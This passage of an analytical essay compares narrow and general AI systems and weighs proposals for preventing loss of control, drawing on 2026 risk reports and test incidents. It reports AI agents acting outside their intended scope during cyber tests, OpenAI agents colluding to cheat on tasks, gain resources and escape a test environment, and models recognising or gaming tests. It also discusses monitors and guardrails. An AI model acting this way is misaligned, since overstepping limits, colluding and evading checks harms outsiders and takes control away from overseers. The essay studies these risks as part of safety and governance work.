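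Well-meaning users can also cause harm by trusting a tool too much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Testing under real conditions can catch such mistakes before patients depend on the software.

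### The general agent with one extreme skill

Most of the Claude break-ins happened when a task was going badly, a way around the obstacle was open and the model showed too little restraint. How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

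That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search of its own records. The two figures come from different tests and count different things, but a low average across many tests is weak evidence about the riskiest ones. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Smaller oversteps during testing and a model's written reasoning can both give warning, but neither is fully reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders can also look for problems, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

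Developers can reduce the risk by closing unnecessary connections, giving agents a working way to abandon a task, and repeating important limits during long runs. Training agents to show restraint also helps, but a closed connection protects outsiders even if that training fails, provided the agent cannot reopen it.

### The specialist that builds or joins other systems

Here the danger comes from skills the original system lacks. The system may help build a successor that has those skills, or pass its results to a partner that has them.

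Developers may notice that research is speeding up or that teams of agents are completing harder tasks, but this evidence is hard to interpret. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

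Developers can lower the risk by testing every successor as a new system, and by testing agents both individually and in teams. People can also keep control of the steps that create new abilities, such as starting a large training run or connecting an agent to new partners.

### Leaving out hacking and persuasion

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately making AI systems narrow as a safety measure. It argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the range of actions open to it) to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system has restricted intelligence because it knows a great deal about one subject and little about others.

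Bengio and colleagues propose starting with a general system that has no goals, which they call a "Scientist AI". It would estimate how likely different answers to a question are, without trying to bring anything about. It could also generate artificial data about a chosen subject, which developers would use to train the narrow system. If that subject includes no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking, Bengio and colleagues expect strong assurance that the narrow system could not escape control by itself, even if it were superhuman at its speciality.

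This goes further than the specialisation Carlsmith discusses, because developers decide before training what knowledge to leave out. It also differs from how companies build leading models now. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies favour general models because learning about many subjects improves reasoning in each. A system trained on one subject may miss that benefit, unless its artificial training data provides some of it.

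Bengio and colleagues attach two caveats, the first of which is collusion. If narrow systems are agents that try to preserve themselves, those with complementary skills might work together against people. Nobody would have to program them to cooperate, because cooperation could help each system achieve its own goal. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a follow-up to the book of that name, describe OpenAI agents that coordinated in 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building superintelligence, but their account is still evidence that AI agents can coordinate harmfully. It is weak evidence about narrow specialists, because the OpenAI agents were general models.

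A narrow system might also find a way to create more capable versions of itself. If it specialised in AI research, leaving out persuasion and hacking would not prevent this, so developers would have to exclude AI research too.

The assurance also covers only escape from human control. An expert system for virology could help someone build a weapon even if it had no hacking or persuasion skills. A pricing program without those skills can still overcharge people.

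Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting a narrow agent's actions to its speciality, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. Their Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. But they say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Protecting people from a superhuman specialist could therefore require a general system that matches the specialist's skill in its field.

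Some researchers consider AI systems without goals the safest kind, but a user could turn even one of these into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out its answers and report the results back to it.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Aguirre would restrict combinations of autonomy, generality and capability instead of particular subjects. A system with only one of these properties is usually the easiest to manage. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous; a small language model, which is general; and AlphaGo, which is highly capable in a narrow domain. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and would need careful management. Keep The Future Human holds that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of all three until developers can guarantee their security.

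Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof that the system has a certain property, for example that people can always shut it down. Engineers can already prove properties like this for short programs, but doing so for a large AI model is much harder.

Aguirre argues that people would lose little by waiting, because narrow tools can help human scientists make most of the same discoveries. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and that this is a real loss. He does not claim that tools are harmless, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger.

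The rule fits the break-ins well, since those highly capable, general models were acting with considerable autonomy. It is a poor fit for the pricing programs, which raised prices for many drivers even though they resemble the auction bot, one of the least worrying systems in Aguirre's scheme. The rule is mainly a defence against losing control, so other laws would have to deal with harm like these price rises.

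Combinations of systems are harder to assess. Aguirre would allow several limited components to form a general, highly capable whole if people could monitor how the components work together and control the result. The "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues describe could have the same components without that control. Regulators would therefore have to examine the components' connections and permissions as well as each component.

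### Thresholds for capabilities and limits on generality

Leading companies mostly base their safety rules on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do. When a model reaches a threshold, the company applies stricter safeguards. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three dangers that Anthropic's August report examines: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also updated the company's thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of weapons.

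In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to keep dangerous skills such as expert hacking and virology away from terrorists and small pariah states. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and having companies block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. They treat superintelligence as a separate problem and define it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rival states would threaten to sabotage one another's superintelligence projects to deter any attempt to gain dominance through them.

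Capability thresholds can apply to narrow and general systems alike, and they can lead directly to a safeguard. But they work only for dangers that someone has thought to list. They may also miss a model that is only moderately good at every step of a harmful project. A threshold for hacking skill does not measure whether the model would use that skill recklessly.

Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish further progress. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Outside reviewers may also doubt a developer's judgement that a model is still below a threshold,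 as METR did with Anthropic's July models.

Even a correctly triggered safeguard can fail. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. As a result, the company raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

A limit on generality is useful against unforeseen combinations of skills because nobody has to predict which skill will be dangerous. But it would not cover the reversed drug-discovery program, and it might restrict a general model that is too weak to do much harm. Generality is also difficult to measure. Aguirre's proposal includes caps on computing power, but better training methods can produce a more general system with the same amount of computing.

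Capability thresholds and limits on generality and autonomy work best together. Thresholds suit preventing misuse, because investigators can often identify the skill an attacker lacks. Limits on generality and autonomy are better suited to preventing loss of control, because a system with many skills may find a way to cause harm that nobody listed. Neither replaces ordinary regulation of products such as pricing software.

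### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the debate confuses capability with power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They divide the usual argument about losing control into two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on giving AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let capabilities grow while preventing AI systems from gaining too much power.

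Narayanan and Kapoor borrow many of their methods for controlling AI from existing engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, audit it regularly and have simpler, more reliable programs watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this voluntarily, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

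The Claude break-ins support part of this view. Closing the connection would have prevented them, and stronger passwords would have stopped some of them. But some capabilities themselves can give a system power. Bengio and colleagues point out that persuasion and hacking allow an AI system to act through people and computers, and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. The OpenAI agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment. Least privilege therefore works only while a system is unable to break the barriers around it.

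Another disagreement concerns how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide because speed matters unusually much in it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, treat games as a useful guide. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They say AI also quickly passed human experts outside games, at predicting protein structures.

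Both examples have clear scores that a program can learn from, so they don't settle what will happen in politics. The newer persuasion experiments don't settle it either, because the listeners risked little by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests in which people could donate a small bonus to charity, because many people do that willingly.

For narrow systems, the distinction between capability and power is most useful when the skill does not itself provide access. People can safely let a chess engine improve indefinitely if they restrict it to playing chess. With a hacking system, they also have to check whether each improvement lets it bypass the barriers they rely on.

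### When the missing skill arrives

Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In METR's October review of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

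If a model cannot complete a necessary step, it cannot cause the harm by that route, whatever its aims. But this protection doesn't show what the model would do if it could complete the step. A developer could measure almost no harm for several generations of models because none could complete one hard step, even as they improved at everything else. Once a new model, a partner or a human helper supplied that step, the earlier measurements would no longer be a guide to how much harm to expect.

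The chance that a multi-step plan succeeds can rise abruptly when a model gets better at the weakest step, because every step must succeed and their chances multiply. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between consequential capabilities and people's capacity to control them:

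*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

The gap at time *t*, *G*(*t*), widens when capabilities grow faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula cannot give a probability of disaster. Knowing whether the gap is growing or constant is also not enough to tell whether protections are adequate. But the formula shows why a developer that relies on a system lacking a skill has to strengthen its other protections before the system gains that skill.

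To do that, the developer would need to say which skill is missing and test every new model for it. That is difficult when the tests are too easy, as METR's were for Mythos 5. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Measuring restraint instead is no easier, since training may just teach a model to pass the test. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.
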